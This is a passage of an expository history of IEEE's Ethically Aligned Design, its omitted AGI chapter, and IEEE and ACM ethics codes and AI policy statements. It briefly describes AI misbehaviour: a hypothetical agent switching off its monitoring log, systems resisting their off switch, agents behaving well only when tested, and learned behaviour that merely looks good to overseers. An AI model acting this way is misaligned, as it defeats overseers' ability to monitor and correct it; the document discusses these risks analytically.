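| Scale of the impact | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not seen since the Industrial Revolution |

The first change corrected a mistake. The complexity of an objective function is a poor measure of capability, because a very capable system can have a very simple objective. A chess program that beats every human only has to maximise its chance of winning. In the online shop example, the engineers' second formula was more complex than their first, but following it did not make the agent more capable. The agent became more dangerous when the engineers let it edit the website, although the formula stayed the same. Under the new wording, this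 is an increase in capability, which the old reference to complexity does not help to explain.

The new wording also has a gap, because a system could work without supervision in many domains and perform badly in all of them. The committee partly filled this gap in a new introduction, which adopted the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition covers both skill and breadth, but a company still can't use it to determine whether its own system is capable enough to need special precautions.

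The introduction also gave a reason to think that AGI might come, which the first draft had not done. It said that several leading laboratories were trying to build AGI, and cited *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Other respondents, who were asked about the automation of every occupation, gave the same chance within about 120 years. The two questions are so similar that the difference is hard to justify, which suggests that the forecasts were not very reliable. Still, they were better than no evidence, and they answered part of the complaint from Artificial General Intelligence Inc. by showing that many experts thought AGI was a serious possibility this century, even if nobody could show that it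 was close.

The committee also warned readers against imagining AGI as a human mind. An aeroplane flies without resembling a bird, and an intelligent machine might likewise have nothing like human compassion or common sense unless someone built them in. The warning applies to the company's prediction of a slave revolt, since resentment is a human reaction to captivity. The risk of resistance remains, however, because the first draft's argument about self-preservation did not depend on emotions.

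A new passage compared the risks of AGI with familiar accidents, such as a robot running over a child's foot. The committee said that unintended behaviour would become more dangerous and harder to correct as systems approached AGI. It added that some AGI designs could probably never be aligned with human interests, whereas the first draft had said only that some development methods made alignment much easier than others. If that was right, a team could work on a design's safety for years and then have to start again. The committee advised developers to analyse how each design would behave as it became more capable, but it had no test for telling which designs could be aligned.

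The committee also expanded the technical goals, asking teams to explore how systems could learn complicated goals from human feedback and examples, even though feedback is expensive and people are inconsistent. Christiano, who had served on the committee, and his colleagues had published such a method in June 2017. In one experiment, people repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. The program learned to predict their choices and used the predictions as a reward. With about 900 comparisons, it trained the robot to do a backflip without anyone having to write a formula for one, which would have been difficult. The method reduces the problem of misspecified objectives but doesn't eliminate it, because a system can learn to do what merely looks good to the person watching.

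### "Alleged" AGI

The overview presents the subject more doubtfully than the section itself. It uses the heading "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", but the section's own title omits "alleged". The overview also says that "according to some theories" unintended behaviour will become increasingly dangerous as systems approach AGI, whereas the committee made the same prediction without that qualification.

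The overview does not explain the word. Its author may have meant that AGI did not yet exist, which was true, or that the idea itself was dubious. Artificial General Intelligence Inc. and some of the Japanese participants would have approved of either meaning, but no published evidence connects their comments with the change. The overview also refers to the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of intelligent systems in its summary of the classical ethics section. This suggests that the author was cautious about ascribing human qualities to machines in general and was not singling out AGI.

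The wording is odd because the overview treats AGI as doubtful but keeps without qualification the claim that some AGI designs probably can't be aligned with human interests. A reader might reasonably wonder how anyone could know this about a technology that is only alleged.

The overview groups AGI with autonomous weapons, affective computing and mixed reality as "Future Technology Concerns". AGI had dropped from fourth in the first draft's summary to near the end of this one, but in the body of the document its section still came before those on personal data and weapons. The category also included technology that already existed. The overview says that some systems had rudimentary synthetic emotions, and the weapons committee had discussed missile defences that were in use. The grouping may simply have been a convenient way to arrange 13 subjects, but for a busy reader it would still have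 separated AGI from the "general principles" and "objectives" that seemed to need immediate attention.

### More regions and more traditions

The new members and the workshops in Japan were part of an effort to make the initiative less North American and European. The effect on the text is clearest in the classical ethics section. The section's committee criticised the "monopoly" of Western traditions on ethics and discussed what Buddhism, Shinto and the African tradition of Ubuntu could contribute. The overview, which had mentioned only Aristotle, now also named Kantian, Confucian, Shinto and Ubuntu ethics. IEEE added the School of Mo, an ancient Chinese rival to Confucianism, in the First Edition.

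Some of these traditions would change what a designer considers. In Ubuntu, a person becomes a person through relationships with others. A privacy setting that lets each user decide alone what to share fits a Western idea of individual autonomy. A designer influenced by Ubuntu might also ask how that decision affects the user's family and neighbours. One person's genetic data, for example, reveals something about all her relatives. The committee did not explain what to do when two traditions lead to different designs.

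The AGI section hardly changed in this respect. It still relied on Bostrom's common good principle, which appeals to widely shared ideals. The second draft contained more material on different cultures' ideals, but the committee did not use it to identify which ideals were widely shared.

An academic at the Japanese workshops said that IEEE's ethics teaching influenced Japanese textbooks but sometimes clashed with Japanese values, and that encouraging American-style whistleblowing was impossible in Japan. The AGI committee relied on researchers to speak out about unsafe laboratories, which would probably fail in a country where they will not do so. Regular inspections by outsiders might work better there, because they don't require employees to accuse their employers.

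### Comments on the second draft

Several commenters on the second draft doubted that companies would follow it voluntarily. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, wrote that trusting self-regulation "has never been wise" and gave banking, cars, medicines and tobacco as examples. He asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. His comment was about the whole document, but it applies especially to the AGI committee's review boards, whose members the companies would choose.

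Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, made a similar point in a comment that was apparently about the AGI committee's advice to make systems safe by design. He agreed with the advice in theory but said that even existing automated systems often fell short in practice, usually because managers worried about cost and schedule, not because engineers didn't know better. He wanted laws that would make companies pay for the accidents they cause. This is a sensible remedy for ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay more than it owns. A firm worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage will bear at most 1% of the cost, so liability alone will not make it careful enough.

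Vlad was also sceptical about transparency. He argued that people use AI for problems that are too hard for them, so they may not understand the solutions even if they can inspect every line of the program. He saw this as a trade-off between risks and benefits, and thought the people affected should help decide it. The AGI committee only wanted developers to know that a system would avoid certain failures, which requires less than a complete understanding. Similarly, a person can check a completed sudoku without knowing how it was solved. But nobody had a comparable check for whether a system would ever try to deceive its operators.

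He made a useful correction on fail-safe design. Stopping is safe for a lift but not for an aircraft's flight management system, which has to keep working in a reduced mode. The same would be true of an AI system that ran a power grid. Its operators would need to be able to shut it down, as the AGI committee wanted, but they would also need a replacement ready.

Rivoire objected to pictures of "men and robots taking over" because she thought sustainability campaigns had shown that fear does not work. In *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology*, Calvo and Peters expected professional organisations and accreditation boards to implement the guidelines once adopted, although nothing obliged these bodies to do so. IEEE (2018) praised the quantity and quality of the initiative's work in a position statement, but the second draft still carried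 a disclaimer that its recommendations did not represent IEEE's views.

IEEE planned to publish the final version in 2019. Members of the initiative would vote on each candidate recommendation, using procedures based on those for standards, and the approved candidates would become recommendations. IEEE also expected to replace the committees' separate sections with chapters organised by theme or principle.

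## The 2019 First Edition and the chapters it left out

IEEE published the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in March 2019. It has about 290 pages and eleven chapters. The first chapter is a guide to the others, and the remaining ten correspond to committees that had written sections of the second draft. That draft had 13 sections, and the First Edition left out three of them, including the one on AGI and superintelligence. IEEE had expected to reorganise the material by theme, but it largely kept the committees' divisions.

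### Pillars, principles and chapters

The framework starts from three pillars. Universal human values means that AI systems should respect human rights, increase well-being and serve all people, not just one company or nation. Political self-determination and data agency means that people should control the data that make up their identity. Technical dependability means that systems should reliably and safely accomplish their objectives while advancing the values "they were intended to reflect". This pillar is the closest to AI safety, but IEEE did not discuss there what happens when a badly chosen objective conflicts with those values, as it did in the online shop.

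Eight general principles are based on the pillars. Five come from the second draft, and the other three, data agency, effectiveness and competence, are new. IEEE links the principles to the pillars in one table and to the ten chapters after the guide in another. The last two columns below give the number of links for each principle.

| Principle | What it requires | Pillars (of 3) | Chapters (of 10) |
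|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights | 2 | 10 |
| Well-being | Make increased human well-being a primary criterion of success | 2 | 10 |
| Data agency | Let people access their data and share them securely | 3 | 9 |
| Effectiveness | Provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose | 1 | 6 |
| Transparency | Make the basis of a decision discoverable | 3 | 6 |
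| Accountability | Provide an unambiguous rationale for decisions | 3 | 7 |
| Awareness of misuse | Guard against misuses and risks | 1 | 7 |
| Competence | Specify the skill that safe operation needs, and adhere to it | 1 | 6 |

IEEE wanted designers to pick the principles relevant to their product, look up the linked chapters and work through the issues and recommendations there. It described this as a simple form of impact assessment. The table linking principles to chapters does little to narrow the reading, because it marks 61 of the 80 possible combinations, and a designer who starts from human rights has to read every chapter. A second kind of mark, for the chapter that covers a principle most fully, is more useful to someone with little time.

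Seven of the eight principles use "shall", the word for a mandatory requirement in an IEEE standard, and the transparency principle uses "should". However, the First Edition was not a standard, so nobody could claim to conform to it. Some of the principles would also be very hard to satisfy. The accountability principle requires an unambiguous rationale for decisions, but the General Principles committee admitted in its discussion of transparency that some tasks "may defy simple explanation".

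### The three new principles

The effectiveness principle is the most practical of the additions. The committee asked the makers of AI systems to define measures of performance, let users and regulators see the results, and explain how far to trust them. It also asked them to combine results from many copies of a system, and gave driverless cars as an example.

If one model of car has an accident every million kilometres on average, a car that travels 10,000 kilometres a year will average 0.01 accidents a year, so its own record is almost no evidence of its safety. A fleet of 5,000 such cars will travel 50 million kilometres a year and have about 50 accidents. The committee recommended reporting confidence intervals, and for a count of 50 the 95% interval is roughly 37 to 66, or 0.7 to 1.3 accidents per million kilometres. A regulator could compare that with the rate for human drivers. But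 the method depends on accidents being fairly common. It provides little evidence about a disaster that no system has yet caused, so that evidence would have to come from analysing the design.

The competence principle concerns the people who operate AI systems. The committee feared that operators would question a system less as its decisions came to seem normal. For instance, a nurse who has seen a program recommend the right dose 500 times may stop checking. The committee wanted the program's makers to specify what she needs to know and to let her override it. It also wanted her hospital to have a written policy on when to do so.

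The committee based the data agency principle on "consent fatigue", the habit of accepting long privacy conditions without reading them. It recommended software that would decide, case by case, who may process a person's data and for what purpose. This software resembles the "algorithmic guardian" in the first draft.

### Review and endorsement

Both drafts had contained only "candidate recommendations". IEEE dropped the word "candidate" from the First Edition because the initiative's members had vetted the text. The review covered consistency between chapters, each chapter's maturity and agreement with IEEE's policy statements. It also took account of IEEE's need to stay neutral, and therefore credible, in areas where it might later become active.

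The IEEE SA Board of Governors then passed a resolution endorsing the First Edition and offering it to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance". Neither draft had received such an endorsement. The governors also praised the initiative for reaching "extraordinary consensus" in under three years.

The governors endorsed the First Edition before its text was final. According to their resolution, the experts were still "in the process of final editing and publishing". IEEE also kept its disclaimer, so a company could cite the governors' support but couldn't quote a particular recommendation as IEEE policy.

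IEEE had planned a vote on each recommendation, but the First Edition's description of its process mentions vetting and no such vote. Readers cannot tell whether a recommendation passed easily or barely, or what the objectors said.

### Three missing chapters

In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked three committees for their "ongoing work" on chapters that it could not include "for timing reasons". Peter Asaro led the committee on autonomous weapons, Monique Morrow and Jay Iorio led the one on extended reality (formerly mixed reality), and Bourgon and Mallah still led the one on AGI. Once the chapters had completed review and IEEE had accepted them, they "could" be added to *Ethically Aligned Design* or published separately. IEEE gave no date and did not promise to publish them.

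The extended reality committee's work had the clearest follow-up. The IEEE Standards Association set up a new activity to continue the work "outlined in the Extended Reality chapter", and it lists eight white papers on subjects such as harassment, medicine and the loss of anonymity. IEEE (2021) published the one on education that December. A week earlier, IEEE had approved a standards project on assessing the ethics of extended reality products. House of Beautiful Business' *Extended Reality (XR) Ethics*, a page about a discussion with Morrow and Havens, lists the chapter among its resources, so IEEE probably released it separately.

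IEEE returned to autonomous weapons too, but the link with the missing chapter is uncertain. In *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, Koditschek mentioned a report on governing such weapons that the Standards Association had issued by about 2021. IEEE's white paper on military AI, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, covers legal requirements and human responsibility throughout a system's life. It aims to inform people who make decisions about these systems, a milder goal than the prohibition the weapons committee wanted in 2016.

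A brief web search found no trace of the AGI chapter after the second draft. It may still exist, since a document on a committee's own web pages can be hard to find. A copy of IEEE's overview uploaded in January 2023 lists the same eleven chapters, but that is weak evidence because the copy may be the 2019 text.

A later IEEE standard on AI governance was also going to leave out AGI, according to a voting member of the group writing it. In an undated submission to the United Nations from The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, the member wrote that the standard, then a few months from release, would cover only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

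### Why the AGI chapter was missing

IEEE gave timing as its only reason. The AGI committee was one of the original eight and had already published two versions of its section, so IEEE cannot have meant that it started too late. Four of the five committees that joined in 2017 got chapters into the First Edition after publishing only one version.

The acknowledgements suggest a more specific explanation, since IEEE wrote that the three chapters had not yet completed their review. This is consistent with the official reason, because a chapter still under review on the publication date is late whatever the cause. IEEE did not explain why the review was unfinished. The committee may have delivered its text late, or the reviewers may have asked for changes.

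The review's neutrality criterion could have counted against the chapter that called for a ban on some weapons, and its maturity criterion against the chapter about machines that did not yet exist. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The omission of extended reality is some evidence that IEEE was not only removing controversial subjects, since few people object to ethical advice on that topic.

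Disagreement about future AI may also explain the omission. Commenters on the drafts had disagreed sharply about AGI, and the second draft's overview had called it "alleged". A dispute over the final chapter is therefore plausible, but no source reports one. The governors' praise for consensus doesn't settle the question, because it concerned the First Edition, which left out the disputed subject.

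The co-chairs may also have been too busy, though no source gives this as a reason. Bourgon helped to run MIRI, and Mallah worked at the Future of Life Institute and sat on the initiative's executive committee. Other volunteers were at least as busy. Havens co-chaired two committees while serving as the initiative's executive director, Chatila co-chaired another while leading the initiative, and all three committees' chapters appeared.

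The unfinished review is therefore the best-supported explanation, though why it was unfinished remains unknown. Timing is a good reason for leaving the chapter out in March 2019, but it doesn't explain why no version seems to have appeared since, especially as IEEE had said that the chapter could be published separately.

### What remained on severe harm

Without the AGI chapter, the First Edition's closest material on severe harm is spread across the general principles and the policy chapter. The principle on misuse is the broadest, requiring creators to guard against "all potential misuses and risks of A/IS in operation". (A/IS, for autonomous and intelligent systems, was the initiative's preferred term for AI.) Read literally, this includes a catastrophe, though "in operation" arguably excludes an accident during training. The committee's examples were much smaller, such as hacked driverless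 cars and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to copy offensive users. The committee also wanted credible experts to "minimize unwarranted fear about A/IS", an aim kept from the first draft.

Under the human rights principle, the committee wrote that AI systems "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control". Of the principles, this comes closest to corrigibility. The AGI committee had asked how to build a system that would not resist correction, but the quoted sentence only states the desired result.

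The competence principle goes a little further and includes operator override and automatic "system shut-down in potentially risky conditions". These are sensible features for a medical program or a factory robot, where an operator may make mistakes or trust the machine too much. The AGI committee had been more worried about a system with an incentive to defeat its own off switch, and training the operator might not make such a system any safer.

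The policy committee warned that without good policies there might be "critical technology failures, loss of life, and high-profile social controversies", and that such events could lead to rules that unnecessarily hinder innovation. It also told policymakers to prepare for more complex interactions between systems and for machine learning to make them less predictable. This warning applies to advanced AI as well as existing products, but neither the policy chapter nor the general principles discuss AGI or superintelligence.

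IEEE's definition of autonomy also draws attention away from general systems. A system counts as autonomous "in a given domain" if it can do its task despite changes in the environment within that domain. A delivery robot that finds its way round roadworks would qualify. The definition doesn't exclude AGI, but it leaves out the AGI committee's 2017 concern about systems that act with increasing autonomy in more and more domains.

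The initiative still had people who knew about AGI. Besides Mallah, they included Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who served on the General Principles committee, and Mark Nitzberg, who ran Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and served on the policy committee. The General Principles committee's reading list included a 2013 MIRI article on transparency in safety-critical systems. So ignorance probably doesn't explain why these two chapters don't discuss AGI.

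### Governments and international bodies

The First Edition had a large audience from the start. IEEE counted more than a thousand participants in the initiative, and the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society invited readers of *Now Available! Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition!* to join a community of over 2,000. But much of the influence IEEE claimed came from the drafts. Pretz (2019) reported in an IEEE magazine article, *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI*, that the two drafts had informed collaborations with the European Commission and Parliament, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and several United Nations bodies.

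The European Commission had appointed a group of experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. According to IEEE, the group's draft explicitly named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source of inspiration. The First Edition cites that draft, so the inspiration must have come from an earlier version. The group's own acknowledgment is stronger evidence than a general claim of influence. Showing which of the group's ideas came from IEEE would require comparing the texts, because respect for rights, transparency and accountability were already common themes in AI ethics.

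The case for IEEE's influence on the OECD's principles on AI is weaker. Desmond reported in *IEEE Initiative on Ethical Design Is Making Headway* that an OECD paper had described a close affinity between the principles and IEEE's work. Both favour safe and transparent systems, fairness and human well-being. But two groups can reach similar conclusions independently. Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe, who served on both IEEE's General Principles and policy committees, also belonged to the OECD's expert group on AI and could have carried ideas in either direction.

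None of these reports mentions the AGI section that both drafts contained. Scholars also cited the First Edition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, for example, lists it alongside the European group's guidelines among policy recommendations on AI.

### Companies and universities

IBM referred to IEEE's work in *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for its designers and developers. Desmond described it as 26 pages long and easy to digest. In one example, the guide advises a team building an AI system for a hotel to let guests turn the system off and to interview people face to face about their needs. A designer could act on this advice the same day, which is harder with IEEE's 290-page report. IBM found the IEEE work worth citing, but the guide doesn't show whether that work changed any IBM product.

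IEEE also produced a shorter version for companies. *The Role of Ethically Aligned Design for Business* (Havens, 2022) lists people from IBM, Google, Salesforce and Intel on the committee behind this version. The committee covered hiring, company culture and how to judge whether a firm was ready to deal with AI ethics. People from large companies are useful contributors to such advice because they know which suggestions their colleagues would ignore, but a company can lend a few employees to a committee without giving them any authority over its products.

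The First Edition announced a university consortium that aimed to reach every engineer at the start of their studies. IEEE also offered working professionals ten courses based on the material. Havens told Desmond that the principles would probably enter university teaching because many contributors were academics. Even if they did, their inclusion on a reading list would not show whether graduates designed anything differently.

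The most direct evidence of practical change would be a product that a company altered, delayed or cancelled after consulting *Ethically Aligned Design*. When Desmond asked for an example of the work in practice, Havens named AJung Moon, a roboticist who sat on the initiative's executive committee and whose institute studied the ethics of AI in health care. As an example of data agency, Havens cited Private Kit: Safe Paths, an app that warned people if they might have met someone with the coronavirus without revealing who it was. The app illustrated the principle well, but Desmond did not report that its developers had used IEEE's recommendations.

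## Codes of ethics and policy statements at IEEE and ACM from 2017

The IEEE code of ethics, unlike *Ethically Aligned Design*, binds every IEEE member. In November 2017, a month before the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out, IEEE's directors voted unanimously to add intelligent systems to the code. ACM replaced its own code in 2018. Both bodies also published policy statements on AI, mainly for governments and companies.

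### Intelligent systems in the IEEE code

An older version of the IEEE Code of Ethics committed members to improving "the understanding of technology, its appropriate application, and potential consequences". Since 2017, members have agreed to help individuals and society understand the "capabilities and societal implications of conventional and emerging technologies, including intelligent systems". This is the code's only reference to AI. It creates a duty to explain the technology, for example by telling a journalist honestly what a chatbot can't do, but no rule about how to build it.

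The directors made a more important change to the first clause. The code that IEEE approved in November 2013 called for members to make decisions consistent with the safety, health and welfare of the public. The 2017 version requires them to hold these "paramount", which puts them ahead of an employer's schedule. It also calls for members to strive to comply with "ethical design", which it does not define. The clause covers dangers of any size, from a faulty heater to a catastrophe. It does not specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before an engineer must act, which is the question that divides people who work on advanced AI.

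IEEE revised its code of ethics partly because interest in AI ethics was growing and groups had been created within IEEE to consider ethical questions. IEEE must publish a proposed change to the code at least three months before the directors decide, and two-thirds of the directors present must approve it. Members can comment but not vote. IEEE can therefore change its code much faster than it can write a standard.

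IEEE revised its code of ethics again in June 2020, the latest revision date in a copy at Idaho State University. In this version, members also agree to protect people's privacy and not to harass anyone or retaliate against a person who reports a violation.

### ACM's 2018 code

ACM's Council adopted a new code of ethics on 22 June 2018, after a two-year process, to replace the one from 1992. ACM (2018) wrote the new code for all computing professionals, including students, but only members have to commit to it.

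Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it.

ACM illustrates the principle with a fictional web filter for schools and libraries. The filter uses feedback from its users to learn which pages to block. Activists feed it misleading input, and it starts to block pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change. ACM concludes that the makers should have protected the filter better against misuse and must now correct it.

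Frequent reassessment works well in this case, because people complain, the makers investigate and children can soon read the pages again, but it fails if the first serious failure is irreversible. A company could release a dangerous system, promise to reassess it every week and arguably satisfy the principle until the disaster. The principle concerns deployment, whereas the AGI committee had also worried about accidents during development. Principle 2.9 is stricter in one respect: where harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". The AGI committee, however, worried most about harms that were possible but hard to predict.

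Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Leaders must monitor how widely a system is integrated, because their responsibilities are likely to change as more people depend on it. If appropriate standards of care do not exist, computing professionals have a duty to make sure someone develops them. Suppose three hospitals use a program to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A fault might delay treatment for a few dozen people. If 3,000 hospitals used the program, the same fault could delay treatment for tens of thousands on the same morning, even though the program is no more intelligent.

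Principle 3.7 is the closest the code comes to addressing catastrophic risk. It avoids the arguments about when AGI will arrive, since leaders only have to consider how many people use a system. Communications of the ACM described the principle as calling for deeper analysis of emergent systems such as machine learning, although the adopted text does not mention machine learning. The principle's weakness is that the duty grows with adoption, so a system that could do enormous damage on its first day would not yet count as infrastructure.

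### An engineer who thinks a system is unsafe

Suppose an engineer is testing an AI agent that can run programs by itself. In six of 200 trials, the agent switches off the log that lets people monitor it. She thinks releasing the agent would be dangerous. Her manager says the trials were artificial and keeps the release date.

The IEEE code requires her to put public safety first and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", but it does not specify to whom. She could reasonably claim that telling her manager was enough, or conclude that she must warn a regulator because the manager did nothing. She must also be honest and realistic about her data and accept honest criticism, so she should report the six failures along with the manager's point about the trials.

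The IEEE code's ban on retaliation gives some protection to an employee who reports a violation, but it binds only IEEE members. If her manager is a member and dismisses her for reporting, she can complain to IEEE, which can expel him. IEEE cannot give her back her job, and the company has not promised to refrain from retaliation.

ACM's code is more detailed and requires her to report any signs of risk. If the company's leaders do not act, she may need to "blow the whistle", but she should first assess the situation carefully, because a misguided report can itself do harm. Her own ethical judgement is the final guide to whether she works on an assignment, so she could refuse to help with the launch.

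Her trial results are probably confidential. ACM allows professionals to disclose confidential information if it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code, but only to "appropriate authorities". She can argue that the company is breaching principle 2.5 if it has no plan to reassess the agent's risks after release, but her argument is weaker if it has one, even though the agent may be just as dangerous. ACM leaves her to work out which authority is appropriate, and there may not be one with power over AI.

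ACM tells companies that people are more likely to raise ethical concerns if they know they will be rewarded for it. Under its code, leaders should reward compliance with ethical policies, but unlike IEEE's code, it has no clause against retaliation.

The older *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly approved as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering, gives her the clearest instruction. It requires engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, so she doesn't need to prove that the agent is dangerous before refusing to sign. She must also disclose the danger to appropriate people or authorities, and managers must not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns. But the company can ask somebody else to sign. None of the three codes cancels a confidentiality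 agreement, so her protection depends on employment law, which varies from place to place.

Engineers at Volkswagen faced a similar choice. The company's software made some diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) note in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* that software engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities. The excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. Reporting a danger to one's superiors is the easy part of all three codes, but in this case it did not prevent the harm.

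### Whether reading the code changes decisions

McNamara and colleagues, then at North Carolina State University, tested whether ACM's code affects what developers say they would do. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer and read 11 short scenarios on topics such as user data, code quality and the responsibility to report a problem. They chose between two actions in each scenario or said they were unsure.

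The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told 90 people that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 78 that the backbone was ACM's code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, for students or professionals. Excluding the two students who apparently spent too little time on the background material did not change this result.

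Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, still thought it admirable of ACM to keep its code up to date. According to NC State (2018), he asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

The result doesn't show that the code has no effect. In the scenario about reporting, 58 of the 78 people who saw the code (74%) chose option A, compared with 56 of the 90 who didn't see it (62%). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 26 percentage points, so the sample was too small to tell whether the true effect in this scenario was zero or fairly large. With 11 scenarios, a gap of this size in one of them could easily be due to chance.

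The control group had been told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code's text adds to a general appeal to behave well. An engineer at a company that never mentions ethics might gain more from the code. On the other hand, the participants faced no pressure from a manager and had no salary to lose, and a code that doesn't affect people's answers to a questionnaire seems unlikely to affect them more under pressure. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no significant effect.

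### Education, law and discipline

Defenders of codes can reply that having people read a code for a few minutes is the wrong test. Communications of the ACM describes how teachers used the 1992 code with students, practitioners used it to support decisions, and the public could use it to judge professionals. It also helped people deal with legal issues. A court might, for example, treat a code as evidence of what a careful engineer would have done. Companies would then have a reason to follow it even if their developers had never read it, a possibility the experiment did not test.

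The reply is reasonable, but a list of uses doesn't show that anyone behaved better as a result. The best evidence concerns education and comes from the same experiment. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the story said they would build the cheating software, and the students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to (*p* = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggested that developers might learn more from the consequences of real decisions than from a code. The comparison was not randomised, however, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

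ACM already teaches with cases and pairs several of them with real events. It also suggests adding ethical questions to ordinary exercises. Students learning to program a queue might imagine that it controls how people leave an aircraft in an emergency, then list the principles that apply. This could well work better than reading the code alone, but it doesn't reach everyone. Of the 105 professionals in the experiment, 51 were familiar with ACM and only 39 knew that it had a code.

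The evidence on discipline is even weaker for AI. No known ACM case shows an engineer losing membership for releasing a dangerous system, so an engineer deciding whether to obey her manager would have little reason to fear ACM more than the manager.

### Policy statements on algorithms and generative AI

Unlike a code of ethics, a policy statement can call for laws that would bind companies. ACM's US policy council published a statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability in January 2017. Its seven principles were awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. In later comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee repeated the argument that institutions using algorithms should meet the same standards as institutions where people make the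 decisions.

If a bank used an algorithm to assess loan applications, for example, its engineers would record where the training data came from, keep enough information for an auditor to investigate a complaint, and test for discrimination. The bank would remain responsible for a refusal even if nobody could explain how the algorithm had reached it. The statement deals with unfair or mistaken decisions about people and does not discuss catastrophic risk, though its audit records might help investigators after a survivable AI accident.

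ACM (2022) followed it with a broader statement covering machine learning and other algorithmic systems. In June 2023, ACM's global Technology Policy Council published eight principles for generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other content. Four came from the 2022 statement. The four new ones dealt with limits on deployment, ownership of creative work, control over personal data and the correction of errors. Under the last two, engineers should let people opt out of having their data used for training and keep a public record of the system's mistakes.

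The introduction to ACM's 2023 document warned that generative AI could cause catastrophic harm and that existing ways of preventing it would probably not be enough. Its deployment principle said that a high-risk system should operate only with adequate safeguards, including a "human in the loop", and a consensus among those concerned that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. This would help the engineer with the unsafe agent more than either code would, because the company would have to justify the release. But ACM did not explain how to measure a catastrophic risk, and a human supervisor may be of little use if the agent can switch off the log.

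IEEE was less direct. Its April 2023 statement, *Ethical Considerations of Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS)* (2023), mentions "new risks or negative consequences for individuals or society" but not a catastrophe or AGI. In it, IEEE endorsed the eight general principles of the First Edition with small changes. Under the principle on misuse, for instance, creators should now also mitigate harms effectively. The Board of Directors approves such statements on behalf of the global membership, according to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), so the principles had gone from a volunteer report with a disclaimer to official policy in four years.

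IEEE-USA, IEEE's American branch, went further that November in *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which said that any AI system likely to cause harm must be properly vetted. It asked the US government to require audits and prevent developers from gaining immunity from liability. Like the First Edition's policy chapter, it aimed to prevent critical failures and loss of life without hampering innovation.

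IEEE-USA's most useful proposal for AI safety was a way to identify features of AI systems that could make existing tests misleading. For example, an agent might behave well only when it can tell that it is being tested. The engineer's manager had dismissed her trials as artificial, and such research might show whether he was right. IEEE-USA's positions do not necessarily reflect IEEE's.

In October 2025, ACM's European policy committee called for a fundamental rethinking of AI regulation in Europe (ACM, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*). IEEE SSIT announced that the first annual IEEE Ethics Week would run from 12 to 20 September 2026 and cited the rapid deployment of generative AI as one reason for it (*Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026*, 2026). A brief web search found no revision of the IEEE code after 2020 or of ACM's after 2018, so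 both codes appear to predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

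## AAAI from the AIES conference to its 2025 panel

AAAI publishes no technical standards, and most researchers know it through its conferences. In 2017 it and ACM founded the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AAAI adopted a code of ethics in 2019, and its current and former presidents published an open letter in 2023. In 2025 a second presidential panel returned to several questions the 2009 panel had left unanswered.

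### A conference for several kinds of worry

ACM's special interest group on AI announced AIES on 20 September 2017. According to ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017), authors had until 31 October to submit papers for a meeting in New Orleans the following February, alongside AAAI's main conference. It is unclear who first proposed AIES.

The call for papers, in AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, gave four examples of public concern: value alignment, data handling and data bias, regulation, and the displacement of workers. The organisers thought computer scientists could not deal with these alone, and invited philosophers, economists, sociologists, psychologists, lawyers, historians and political scientists. Value alignment was the concern most closely connected with AGI. The *Proceedings of the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, edited by Jason Furman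 and others, also included "controlling AI" among its topics.

IEEE had given AGI its own section in *Ethically Aligned Design*, which made it possible to drop the subject by removing that section. AIES had no such section, but it also had nobody responsible for making sure the conference covered AGI, so coverage each year depended on what people submitted and what reviewers accepted.

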